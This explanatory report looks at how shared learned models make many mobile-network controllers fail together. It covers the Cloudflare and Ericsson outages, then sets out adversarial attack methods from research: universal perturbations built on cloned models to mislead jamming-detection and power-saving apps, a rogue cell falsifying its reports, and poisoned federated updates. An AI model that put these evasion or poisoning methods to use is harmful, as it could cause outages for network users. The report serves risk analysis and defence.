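# Cascading failure when many network controllers rely on one shared learned model

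## Network controllers, shared models and two ways failures multiply

A network controller is software that reads measurements from part of a communication network and automatically changes that part's settings. Engineers used to write its rules by hand. Mobile operators now replace many of those rules with a policy, a learned rule for turning measurements into actions. They often run the same model, or close variants of it, at many sites. This saves money and tends to improve results at each site. But a single flaw can make many controllers err at once, and the sites that still work may then receive more traffic than they can carry.

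### One decision, from measurement to setting

Traffic steering divides phones among neighbouring cells, a cell being the area that one set of antennas serves. Suppose cell A is using 92% of its radio capacity and its neighbour B is using 40%. A controller receives these figures in its telemetry, the stream of measurements that the network sends it, along with data rates, lost packets and the strength at which phones receive each cell. The policy takes these measurements as input and outputs an action. A phone near the border normally moves from A to B when B's signal is stronger than A's by a fixed margin, say 3 decibels. Here the action is to lower that margin to zero, so phones that receive B better than A, but by less than 3 decibels, now move too. At the next reading, A is using 78% of its capacity and B is using 54%. If B begins to fill up, the controller raises the margin again.

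An engineer's version of this controller would contain a rule such as "above 90%, lower the margin", but a learned policy has no such rule. It is a function, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of taking action a after observation o. The standard notation is π_θ(a | o), where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, describe reinforcement learning as the preferred way to obtain such policies for the newer kind of radio network. The program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, perhaps for higher throughput, and training adjusts θ to favour the actions that earned more. The resulting policy can cope with conditions that nobody listed in advance, but it can also fail on conditions that training never included, and an engineer looking for the fault in the model file will find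 only numbers.

### Where the controllers sit

The radio access network consists of the antennas, base stations and links that connect phones to the rest of a mobile network. Manufacturers long sold it as a closed package, with their own hardware, software and connecting protocols. The open radio access network, a concept that dates from 2018, splits the package into parts that different suppliers can provide. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes how three units (radio, distributed and central) together do the work of the old base station, while two software platforms above them host control applications.

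The platforms are called "RAN intelligent controllers", but the applications on them make the decisions, so each application is a controller in the sense defined above. Applications on the near-real-time platform, called xApps, complete their loop in 10 milliseconds to 1 second. They read data and send commands through an interface called E2, and might classify interference or steer traffic. Applications on the non-real-time platform, called rApps, take longer than a second and handle slower matters such as switching off lightly used equipment to save power. The non-real-time platform also sends policy guidance to the near-real-time one through an interface called A1 and manages the training and updating of models, so a mistake there can reach many fast controllers at once.

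Agents built on large language models form a newer layer. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which went live in Germany in November 2025, is one of the better documented. According to the company, one agent searches public sources for upcoming events and estimates their size, a second compares the expected crowd with the capacity and current load of nearby antennas, and a third reallocates resources or changes the configuration.

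Such models are too slow for the fastest control loops. In *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G*, Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a strict division of work. A large model in the cloud sets goals over seconds to minutes, and small local agents adjust the radio within milliseconds. If the large model goes offline, the local agents carry on with the goals they have. This division gives much less protection when the large model keeps running but works badly, because a poor goal that passes the automatic checks still reaches every local agent. In *6G Needs Agents*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) likewise want checks between a language model's proposal and its execution. They also note that most AI in wireless networks is still narrow, with one model for one well-defined function.

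### Why operators share models, and how

Ghassemi and colleagues argue for pretraining a model once and reusing it across many sites and tasks, because training takes far more resources than running a copy. They simulated a city street in which a panel of reflecting elements directs signals around obstacles, and compared a controller that worked from raw radio measurements with one that first passed them through a model pretrained on data from many places. At the highest noise level they tested, the controller with the pretrained model got 24.1% more data through the same spectrum.

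Pooled data is another reason to share a model. *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) reports a survey of 50 large operators and interviews with five specialists. Ericsson, which sells rApps, commissioned the study. One interviewee, a director at a Western European operator, preferred rApps from a large vendor because the vendor had trained its algorithms on extensive data and had experience with operators worldwide. Easier maintenance also favours sharing. In the survey, 72% expected to license rApps mainly as an online service, and they saw automatic updates as one of the top benefits. But the operators also want a wider mix of outside and in-house applications over the next two to five years, which could reduce sharing unless the new suppliers all start from the same base model.

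Controllers can share a model in several ways, some easier to see than others. In one, the operator copies the same weights file to every site. Two controllers that receive the same input then compute the same output, apart from any randomness that the designers added deliberately.

Parameter sharing is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several controllers learn at the same time in a common environment. The controllers share a single set of weights, θ, which is updated during training from all of their experience. Each controller applies θ to its own observations, often with an identifying number attached, so controller 7 may act differently from controller 8 even in the same conditions.

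Federated averaging allows sites to learn jointly without pooling their raw data. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting weights to a server. The server averages them in proportion to the amount of data behind each:

θ = Σ (n_k / n) θ_k

where θ_k is the set of weights from site k, n_k is the number of training samples there and n is the total. If a site with 3,000 samples arrives at 0.2 for some weight and a site with 1,000 samples arrives at 0.6, the new value is 0.3, and both sites begin the next round from it. Such a system looks decentralised because the data never leave home. After every round, though, all the sites hold the same model.

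With a common pretrained base, suppliers or sites start from one general model and adjust it for their own purposes, so the final weights differ. In the experiment by Ghassemi and colleagues, the base has about 600,000 weights, few enough to run at a radio site, and gives the controller a summary of radio conditions to work from. If two controllers use that summary, both lack anything it leaves out. A shared origin is even harder to see when models have a common teacher. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Small models with the same teacher may differ in size and structure and share no weights, but may still have copied the same mistakes. Experiments are needed to show how often a weakness survives such differences.

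Products now on the market can share a base model without it being obvious. Deutsche Telekom built RAN Guardian on Google's Gemini models, and the research firm TeckNexus reports that Nokia, the equipment maker, has put six agents that also run on Gemini into its fault-management product. The two companies may use different versions of Gemini and have certainly built different software around it, so a flaw in one product need not appear in the other. But an inventory that lists only product names and suppliers would not show that the two products are related.

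### Common cause and cascade

In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because of one thing they share, even if they aren't connected to each other. A hundred controllers in a hundred towns can all go wrong on the same morning because an attacker has found an input that misleads their shared model, or because each received the same faulty update. One bad file similarly disrupted the worldwide network of the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

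In a cascade, the failure of some components overloads or misleads the rest, some of those then fail too, and the process may continue. The components that fail later may share nothing with the first ones except the traffic they serve or the messages they rely on.

A common-cause failure can start a cascade. For example, five neighbouring cells each carry 80 units of traffic and can carry 100, so each has 25% headroom (the extra load it can take above its normal load). The controllers of cells 1 and 2 run copies of the same power-saving model, while cells 3, 4 and 5 use other software. An update to the base stations changes the unit in which they report traffic. The model now classifies busy cells as idle, and both copies switch their cells off. At this point the common-cause failure is confined to the two cells that share the model. But the 400 units of traffic now fall on the other three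 cells, about 133 each, and all three overload even though their controllers have no fault. If only cell 1 had switched off, the other four would have carried exactly 100 units each and the service would have held.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. More spare capacity in cells 3 to 5 would have stopped the cascade, but it would not have kept cells 1 and 2 from failing. Using different models in cells 1 and 2 might have kept one of them running, which would have been enough to prevent the cascade.

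Overload is the familiar route for a cascade. Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Model Agents*, work through another, in which one agent misleads the next:

1. A cell fails, and a mass of devices tries to connect to its neighbour.
2. Their requests fill the neighbour's control channels, so that it can no longer assign capacity to the users it already had. Its data channels empty, and measured use may fall below 2%.
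3. An anomaly-detection agent whose training covered only data traffic classifies the cell as idle.
4. It recommends switching off the cell's second carrier, an additional block of radio spectrum.
5. An energy-saving agent, whose goal the recommendation suits, carries it out, and congestion that would have passed becomes an outage.

Every measurement in the chain is correct and every message is valid. Chergui and colleagues constructed the case as an illustration, so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would occur. If every cell used the same anomaly-detection model, each cell reached by a wave of reconnecting devices would get the same wrong classification, and each further outage would send out another wave.

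### How far deployment has gone in 2026

TM Forum, an industry association, grades the autonomy of networks from Level 0, manual operation, to Level 5, full autonomy. At Level 4 the software observes, analyses, decides and acts, while people still help set the goal. Telecoms Tech News (2026) explains that an award at that level covers only one job in one part of a network. By June 2026 TM Forum had made 40 such awards to 17 operators. One went to Australia's NBN Co, with Ericsson, for a system that deals with a weather condition that bends radio signals. The system predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause, applies a fix and can undo it.

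Across all their operations, most operators are between Levels 2 and 3. In van der Lande and colleagues' survey, 58% placed themselves at Level 2 and 14% at Level 3, and 53% expected to be at Level 3 within two years. These figures may well overstate how automated operators are, since the survey included only those with automation projects already under way. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), executives at Blue Planet, which supplies automation software, said that operators publicly claim to be between Levels 3 and 4, and that one extremely large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet has a commercial interest in describing its customers as behind, but its executives' remark fits the surveys better than the operators' public claims do.

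People still approve many of the important changes. Nokia's agents analyse and recommend, but engineers must approve any action that affects the network. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the operator keeps human approval for critical changes. Cisco, another equipment maker, says in *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026) that most of its customers want a recommendation they can check before anything happens. In November, *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) still described execution without human intervention as the industry's longer-term ambition.

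Some loops still run without anyone watching each step. Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that RAN Guardian started over 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month, and the company is extending the agent to the Czech Republic and Croatia. A North American engineering lead told van der Lande and colleagues that when a site goes down, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to fill the gap, "and we just let it run". This works very well when a single site fails, but it also automatically moves load onto the sites still running, which is the first step of a cascade if many sites fail at once.

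An engineer can review and approve a change that takes minutes, but not each decision of an xApp that completes its loop in under a second. Engineers can review only what goes into these fast controllers, namely the model, its updates and its goals. Many controllers share these inputs, so a flaw that a reviewer misses can affect all of them. The number of controllers is likely to grow, since 94% of the surveyed operators plan to have AI agents coordinating several rApps within two years.

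### A network of 100 controllers

Real networks are too irregular for simple arithmetic, so this example uses an invented network of 100 controllers. Each controller manages an equal area that carries 1 unit of traffic and can carry 1.25, a headroom of 25%. Each has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. Failing here means that the controller's area stops carrying traffic. This is more severe than a crash of the controller's software, after which equipment often keeps running on its last settings.

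Assume that the lost traffic spreads evenly over the areas that remain. After k failures each survivor carries 100 / (100 − k) units.

| Controllers lost | Load on each survivor | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.25 | holds |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | holds |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.25 | holds, with nothing to spare |
| 21 | 1.27 | 1.25 | all 79 survivors overload |

The network thus survives 20 losses, but the 21st brings down all the remaining areas at once, because equal areas with equal headroom reach their limit together. This assumes that traffic from the lost areas spreads evenly over the rest, which is optimistic. In practice, it goes mostly to nearby cells, which can overload long before the network as a whole runs out of capacity.

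The 1% describes each controller individually. It fits both a network that loses about one controller a month and a network that runs for years without a loss and then loses all 100 on the same day.

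## Listing what the controllers have in common

The example network could lose its controllers one at a time or all on the same day, depending on what they share. To find out what they share, the operator needs an inventory that records each controller's product and supplier, and also the files, data and services it depends on.

### What to record

Each record has eight entries:

- Weights and version: the model file and its hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents. Two files with the same hash are identical, whatever their suppliers call them.
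- Base model or teacher: the model that the supplier adapted, or the one whose outputs it used for training. Often only the supplier knows this.
- Training data: the data sets and simulators behind the model, and the networks and period they cover.
- Feature definitions: a feature is one of the quantities that a model takes as input, such as the share of a cell's capacity in use over the last minute. The entry names the file that defines the features and the program that writes this file.
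- Telemetry source: the collectors, databases and clocks that supply the measurements.
- Runtime software: the program that loads the model and carries out its decisions, with its version, its libraries and the expiry dates of its security certificates.
- Update channel: the server that delivers new models and files, the people who can publish on it, and the time a change takes to reach every site.
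- Fallback: whatever takes over when the controller stops, in the same detail as the controller itself.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run several language-model agents, starts with similar questions: whether all the agents use one base model, whether their fine-tuning data and objectives are similar, and whether their prompts are alike. The record for a controller built on a language model should therefore include its prompt as well as its weights. According to the guide, different base models often have overlapping training data and similar designs. Two different names in the base-model column therefore don't prove that the controllers are independent, and only tests can show how much a distilled model has inherited from its teacher.

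Once the records are complete, the operator takes one entry at a time, counts how many controllers have the same value, and marks every value that occurs more than once. If a supplier refuses to disclose something, it is safer to count its controllers with the largest known group until it does. The operator also checks what each marked item directly depends on. For example, two telemetry collectors may take their time from the same clock, which makes the clock a shared item too.

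Suppose five suppliers, A to E, each provide 20 controllers in the example network. The last column gives the size of the largest group of controllers with the same value.

| Entry | 1–20 | 21–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–100 | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and version | A 3.1 | B 7.0 | C 2.2 | D 1.4 | E 5.0 | 20 |
| Base model or teacher | base M | base M | teacher M | base N | none | 60 |
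| Training data | set P | set P | not disclosed | set Q | set R | 60 |
| Feature definitions | file F | file F | file F | file F | file F | 100 |
| Telemetry source | collector 1 | collector 1 | collector 2 | collector 2 | collector 2 | 60 |
| Runtime software | X 5.2 | X 5.2 | X 5.2 | X 5.2 | Y 4.9 | 80 |
| Update channel | server U | server U | server U | server U | server V | 80 |
| Fallback | A 3.0 | last settings | fixed rules | fixed rules | last settings | 40 |

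This network can survive the failure of any one supplier's model, because it can lose 20 controllers and the other 80 areas can carry the load. But suppliers A and B adapted their models from model M, and supplier C trained its own on M's outputs, so 60 controllers run models derived from M. If a flaw in M stopped all 60, each of the remaining 40 areas would face 2.5 units of traffic with a capacity of 1.25. The operator also publishes file F to everyone, so an error there could leave no areas running.

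These counts are upper limits, because a flaw in M may not stop every controller that descends from M, and a change to F might harm only the models that depend heavily on the changed feature. The counts show where a single fault could cause more failures than the network can tolerate, and so which shared items to examine first.

### Cloudflare's feature file

File F closely resembles a real file used by Cloudflare. Cloudflare handles visitors' requests on behalf of many websites, and every request passes through a proxy, a program that runs on machines around the world. One module of the proxy uses a learned classifier to give each request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or an automated program sent it. Website owners can use the score to block bots. The classifier reads its list of features from the file. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare regenerated the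 file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

On 18 November 2025 that file brought down much of Cloudflare's service. Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a change of permissions in the database that produced the file. The query that listed the features retrieved the columns of a table, which the database presented under the name "default" but whose underlying data it stored in "r0". Before the change, the query returned only the columns in "default". The new permissions also made the columns in "r0" visible, and because the query didn't specify which location to use, it began to return duplicates.

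The module had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and about 60 were in use. The file with the duplicates exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, but the list must have more than tripled to go from about 60 features to over 200.) The newest version of the proxy had no code to handle this error, so it crashed, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website.

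| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 to 11:28 | Errors begin; Cloudflare gives both times |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two dependent services switch to an older version of the proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
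| 14:30 | An earlier, good file is in place worldwide; most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services run normally |

The engineers took two hours to identify the file, partly because the network kept recovering. They were introducing the new permissions to one part of the database cluster at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran somewhere on the cluster. It produced a bad file if it reached a part with the new permissions, and a good one otherwise. Either file then spread rapidly across the network. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes the pattern from outside, with the same test of a service succeeding, failing and succeeding again at five-minute intervals. Once every part of the cluster had the new permissions, all the files were bad and the failure became constant.

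Internal faults seldom come and go like this, so the engineers first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with requests. Cloudflare's status page then went down too. This was a coincidence, but it looked like further evidence of an attack because the page runs entirely outside the company's network. Changing the database gradually was a sensible precaution, but it gave no protection here because the file that depended on the database still went to every machine at once. Cloudflare has since promised, among other reforms, to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input.

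The Cloudflare outage was an accident caused by a faulty input file for a learned classifier. Nobody attacked a control policy, and nothing in Cloudflare's account points to a fault in the classifier's weights. The outage is therefore poor evidence about whether an attacker could mislead many controllers through their shared model. It is much better evidence about the risk of sending the same file to many machines, since this one disabled machines worldwide within minutes even though each machine's software ran as written.

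Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one when a bad file affected both. The new version crashed and returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots by score turned away many real people. Websites on the old version that didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected. Running two versions reduced the damage but did not prevent a common failure, because both read the same file. At 13:05, engineers moved two services back to the old version to limit the damage.

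For a network controller, the old proxy's behaviour could be more dangerous than a crash, which sets off alarms within minutes. A power-saving controller that accepted a default value of zero for traffic would switch off busy cells while its own software appeared healthy. The runtime entry in the inventory should therefore also record whether the software stops, keeps its last settings or carries on with a default when it receives invalid input.

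The failure also caused overload. Debugging software automatically added details to each error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processor time to slow other responses. After the good file was restored, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard from about 14:40 to 15:30.

Many of Cloudflare's customers learned only that day which of their services relied on it. ThousandEyes wrote that "the common dependency becomes visible only during failures." The first customers to redirect visitors to their own servers did so at around 11:48, when Cloudflare confirmed the problem. The social network X switched at around 13:40 and became reachable again, though network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. ThousandEyes also found that the failures were concentrated among services that used bot management. An inventory would have needed to record that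 module to identify roughly the right group, because recording only "Cloudflare" would have included too many services.

### An expired certificate at operators in several countries

The machines in that outage all belonged to one company, but in December 2018 a single fault stopped mobile data at several companies whose only connection was a shared supplier. O2 in Britain lost its data services at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December. SoftBank in Japan detected the same fault nine minutes later, at 1:39 p.m. local time.

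Both operators ran Ericsson's SGSN-MME, software in the core of a mobile network that keeps track of phones and manages their connections. According to Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), the main cause was an expired certificate in two versions of the software. Programs use these digital credentials to prove their identity, and each one is valid only until a set date. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) adds that the same software failed simultaneously at other operators across 11 countries.

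SoftBank had its Ericsson switches in two centres, Tokyo and Osaka. Two sites are a good defence against a fire or an earthquake, but all the switches ran the same software, which had worked for nine months, and reached the expiry date together. When 4G failed, a surge of traffic made the 3G network hard to use too, so a common-cause failure had started a cascade. SoftBank restored service after nearly four and a half hours by reverting to an older version of the software.

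O2 needed almost 23 hours to restore service, and the outage affected all of its 25 million direct customers. *O2 network outage* (2019), the investigation by the British regulator Ofcom, found that the certificate was hardcoded, or written into the program itself. Nobody had told O2 about this. Ofcom considered O2's tests of new software robust, but they were not designed to catch this kind of error. Finding a fix took around 12 hours, and O2 then restored service in phases so that returning traffic would not overload the network.

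An inventory would have shown O2 how many of its machines ran the same software version, but it would have included the certificate's expiry date only if O2 had asked Ericsson for it and Ericsson had answered. Ofcom concluded that O2 had not broken its obligations, but it now expects operators to seek specific assurances from suppliers about how they manage certificates, and to be able to show that they did. It stressed that outsourcing part of a network does not excuse an operator from its duty to keep the network available.

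The Australian operator Telstra also relied heavily on Ericsson, but it told iTnews (*Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*) that the fault had not affected it, presumably because it did not run either of the two versions. A record that listed only the supplier would have grouped Telstra with O2 and SoftBank.

No operator could have counted the whole group from its own records, since O2, for example, cannot see SoftBank's inventory. Ericsson could have, and a national regulator could have done so for its own country. An operator that plans to rely on a competitor's network in an emergency should therefore ask which software versions the competitor runs.

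### Does the platform matter more than the model?

The Ericsson failure involved no learned model, and Cloudflare's began outside the model. Both seem to support the view in Daws (2026), *AI agent libraries risk becoming telecom's new OSS trap*, that "the AI model underneath is not the risk—the bus is". A message bus is a shared channel through which AI agents or other programs exchange events and tasks. Oguz Sunay of Nokia takes a similar position in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*. He expects that whoever controls the context layer, the shared information on which agents base decisions, could have more influence over a network than the company that hosts its main software. But he also lists models, along with policies and context, as sources of dependence.

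Daws and Sunay are concerned with lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier, but the remedy for lock-in can increase the risk of common failure. OpenAN, a project that China Mobile and Huawei contributed, is an example. According to LF Networking, the project extends A2A, an existing protocol for messages between agents, with a task format for network operations and a way to publish network events. The project has also released the code of its runtime, which TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust this is the layer that fixes it* welcomes as a foundation that any operator or vendor can build on. An open runtime makes it easier for an operator to change suppliers, but if most suppliers adopt that same runtime, the operator's runtime entry will stay the same after the change. A common protocol is less of a worry, because suppliers can write separate programs for it that share only the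 errors in the specification.

A recent attack shows how widely a fault in a shared library can spread. LiteLLM is a library through which programs call language models from many suppliers. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into it through another component, and the code stole passwords and keys. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the reach at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. An organisation's exposure depended on its update settings, whichever models it used. According to Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the malicious release reached only those who installed or upgraded the library from the public package index during a window of about five hours and had not pinned their systems to an earlier version.

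Experiments give the platform view some further support. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 29,000 runs in which researchers inserted faults into the messages between agents. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks, because the information had another path, while those in chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The same weights could presumably be used in either arrangement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study that attributed roughly a third of failures in such systems to poor coordination between agents. That is a large share for one cause, but the other two thirds came from other causes, including the models.

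Reid and colleagues argue that standardising on one agent model across a large organisation simplifies control and testing but exposes the whole organisation to any flaw in that model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) considers it established that agents with the same base model may fail together. But the most precise figure it cites comes from a system of three classifiers of different types, which made errors together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Since the classifiers did not share weights, the figure is better evidence about the effects of common data and hard cases than about those of common models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of joint failures from both shared base models and shared tools, and notes that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

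The evidence so far favors the platform view. The Cloudflare, Ericsson and LiteLLM failures spread through a feature file, a certificate and a library, respectively, not through a model's weights. This is also what we should expect, because one platform usually hosts several models and so tends to be shared by more controllers. In the example, 80 controllers share the runtime software and 60 share model M. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) groups models and platforms together in its most basic category, which covers the failure of any single widely adopted "AI model or platform". That is sensible for the inventory, since this stage is about how many controllers depend on each item, whatever kind of item it is.

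The record is lopsided, however, because operators have run ordinary software for decades and learned controllers for only a few years, so models have had much less opportunity to cause a large outage. A model's mistakes are also easier to miss. If Cloudflare had run only its old proxy that morning, websites would have mistaken a great many people for bots, but there would have been no wave of error pages.

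An operator with limited time should still begin with feature files, runtime versions and update channels, because it can check most of them without a supplier's help and they have already caused real outages. The model entries also need attention because rolling back may not fix a fault in a shared base model. Cloudflare and SoftBank both recovered by restoring an older version that did not have the fault, but a weakness that M has had from the start would also be present in older models built on M. In the example, controllers 1 to 20 would fall back from A 3.1 to A 3.0, and both versions descend from M.

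## Tracing how one weakness reaches many controllers

The inventory's counts are upper limits, and an attack may fall well short of them. How far it spreads depends on what the attacker can alter. An evasion attack alters a model's inputs while it runs. Poisoning corrupts the data or updates a model learns from. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone trains into a model and that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Separate telemetry can contain an evasion attack, but it does nothing against poisoning.

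### Altered measurements at run time

A classifier divides its possible inputs into regions, one for each output. If an input lies near a boundary, a small change in the right direction moves it into another region and changes the output. Copies of one model have the same boundaries, so the same change works on every copy that receives the same input.

Controllers in different towns don't receive the same input, however, and an alteration computed for a crowded cell may do nothing to a quiet one. A universal perturbation removes much of this protection. It is one fixed alteration u for which

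C(x + u) ≠ C(x) for at least a share 1 − ζ of inputs x, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

where C(x) is the model's output for input x, ε limits the size of the alteration and ζ is the share of inputs on which it may fail.

Early studies of attacks on learned radio control usually assumed that the attacker already had the model. Gajjar and colleagues describe two studies that Ergu and colleagues published in 2024 on controllers trained to allocate radio resources. In one, false signal readings lowered users' data rates and disrupted services that need very short delays. In the other, small changes to the measurements in a vehicle network increased packet loss. The attacker had full access to the model in both studies, which an operator could reasonably dismiss as unlikely.

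Gajjar and colleagues drop that assumption. Their attacker doesn't know the target model's weights or design, but can read its inputs, observe its decisions and change some of the measurements it receives. A malicious application that the operator has installed could do all this, because xApps exchange measurements through a shared database. The platform checks each application's certificate and assigns it a role, but a role that mistakenly includes write permission gives the attacker enough access. Most platforms don't monitor how an application behaves after installation. The attacker might instead be an outside partner company that receives network analytics or supplies data to rApps.

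The attacker records inputs and decisions, trains a clone on them, and uses the clone to compute the alteration. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work on another.

A universal perturbation suits tight time limits because an attacker can compute it beforehand and then add it to each input. Computing a separate alteration for each input, even with a fast method, took 1.4 seconds per input on one clone and 4 seconds on a larger one, while an xApp must complete its loop within a second. At those speeds, 64.5% and 87.5% of the inputs would have gone through unaltered. The attacker must keep adding the universal perturbation, though, because a fast controller soon takes a new reading and can correct its mistake.

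The first target was an xApp that detects jamming by classifying spectrograms, which are images of a signal's strength by time and frequency. Gajjar and colleagues tried clones of several designs, using universal perturbations of increasing size. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Design of the clone | Agreement with target before attack | Target's accuracy, ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
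| Same as target | 98.9% | 94.8% | 60.3% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 99.4% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 99.3% | 84.7% | 59.8% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 99.3% | 89.5% | 76.4% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 99.7% | 89.8% | 72.0% |

The smallest alteration had almost no effect, so this attack needs changes large enough that a monitor might notice them. The table also shows that how often two models agree on ordinary inputs is not a reliable guide to whether they share weaknesses. The ResNet clone agreed with the target on 98.8% of inputs and the single-layer clone on only 62.3%, yet the single-layer clone produced the more damaging attack at the largest alteration size.

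Gajjar and colleagues tested the effect on a network using real radio equipment with one phone and a jammer. Normally the xApp detects the jamming, and the base station then adapts how densely it packs data into the signal. Under the universal attack, the xApp missed the jamming and the base station kept a fixed setting. More blocks of data arrived with errors, and throughput fell. The paper plots these results as curves but does not give the average loss. An attack that computed a new alteration for each input did less harm because the alteration often came too late.

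The second target was a power-saving rApp. Each sector had one wide-area coverage cell and two smaller capacity cells for busy periods. The rApp reads how heavily these cells and their neighbours are loaded and chooses among six actions, which switch one or both capacity cells on or off. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked it with 40 days of measurements from a real city network. Since some wrong actions do far more harm than others, they computed a universal perturbation that pushes the model towards one chosen action. At ε = 0.5, the perturbation computed on the best clone forced that action in 68.8% of attempts and caused some error in 90.0%. Computing it on the target model itself raised these figures to 78.6% and 95.3%.

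They then ran the rApp in an emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at a busy time. The phones on those cells moved to the coverage cell, which was already serving its own phones, and throughput dropped suddenly. This overload is a small-scale example of how a cascade starts. The paper again shows a curve but gives no percentage.

The success rates come from one model receiving many inputs, but they also allow a rough forecast for many copies receiving different inputs at once. If a perturbation forces the attacker's chosen action on 68.8% of inputs, and the attacker adds it to the inputs of 40 copies, about 28 copies should take that action. In the example network, losing 28 areas would overload all the others. The actual number could be well above or below 28, because the inputs at any one moment are not a random sample. In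 the evening most cells are busy together, so the perturbation might work on nearly all of them or on very few.

### Defences within the model and outside it

Gajjar and colleagues tested two common defences. In adversarial training, the developer adds altered inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. Their training set had 10,500 altered examples and 1,500 ordinary ones. In defensive distillation, a second model learns from the probabilities the first model assigns to each possible answer, which should smooth the second model's decision boundaries and make them harder to exploit.

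Distillation and adversarial training both made the attack on the jamming detector harder. Distillation forced the attacker to increase the average distance between original and altered inputs by 0.05 and adversarial training by 0.16, but the attack still succeeded at a distance of about 0.35. On the power-saving rApp, adversarial training was generally better, though distillation did better against small alterations. The result for adversarial training probably overstates its benefit, because the defenders made their examples with the same clone design that the attacker used, which a real defender would have to guess.

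An operator would presumably copy the hardened model to every site. An attack would take more effort, but a successful one could still reach just as many controllers.

Separate telemetry limits an attack's reach more directly, because the attacker must gain write access to each source. Some attacks don't need that access, though. Gajjar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which weak radio signals from outside misled learned wireless systems. Such an attacker would need a transmitter within range of every target, which would limit the spread. Using different weights also helps, but the clones show that an alteration that works on one design can work on another.

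### A cell that misreports its own condition

Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025), in *Rogue Cell*, consider networks in which several companies operate cells and pay one another for serving customers. A dishonest operator can profit by attracting phones that other cells would serve better, and can do this without breaking into any database.

In one studied system, an xApp finds phones with unusual service quality, a second predicts the quality each nearby cell could offer, and a third uses those predictions to decide whether to move a phone. A malicious cell trains a substitute for the predictor and uses it to work out false reports about its own condition that make the real predictor forecast better service than the cell can deliver.

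Aizikovich and colleagues simulated six cells and 50 moving phones. The malicious cell served an average of 4.27 phones normally and 10.61 during the attack, about two and a half times as many. The abstract describes this as "248.5% greater", but 10.61 is 248.5% of 4.27, which is an increase of 148.5%. The number of phones served by an honest neighbouring cell fell from 14.34 to 8.21, and to 7.23 when a second cell joined the attack.

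Different weights would not have protected that neighbour, because the predictor already fits a separate small statistical model for each nearby cell. The damage spread through the shared decision about where phones should go. Independent evidence about each cell is more useful. Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector that compares a cell's reports with those of the whole network. It classified 99.2% of the test reports correctly, compared with 91.7% for a version that examined each cell alone. They did not test the detector against an attacker who adapts to it.

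### Poisoned updates in shared training

In federated averaging, an attacker who controls a few participants can harm another controller without touching its telemetry, software or site, because the server mixes those participants' updates into the model that everyone receives.

Suppose that all 100 controllers in the example network train one model together, with equal amounts of data, and that an attacker controls 15 of them. The correct value of some weight is 0.3, and the attacker's controllers always report 2.3. If the other 85 report the correct value, the server computes

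0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 2.3 = 0.6

and all 100 begin the next round with a weight that is 0.3 too high. Suppose further that each honest controller's own training removes half of this error. They report 0.45, but the attacker reports 2.3 again, and the average rises to about 0.73. It eventually settles near 0.82. The honest controllers correct the weight in every round, and the average brings the error back.

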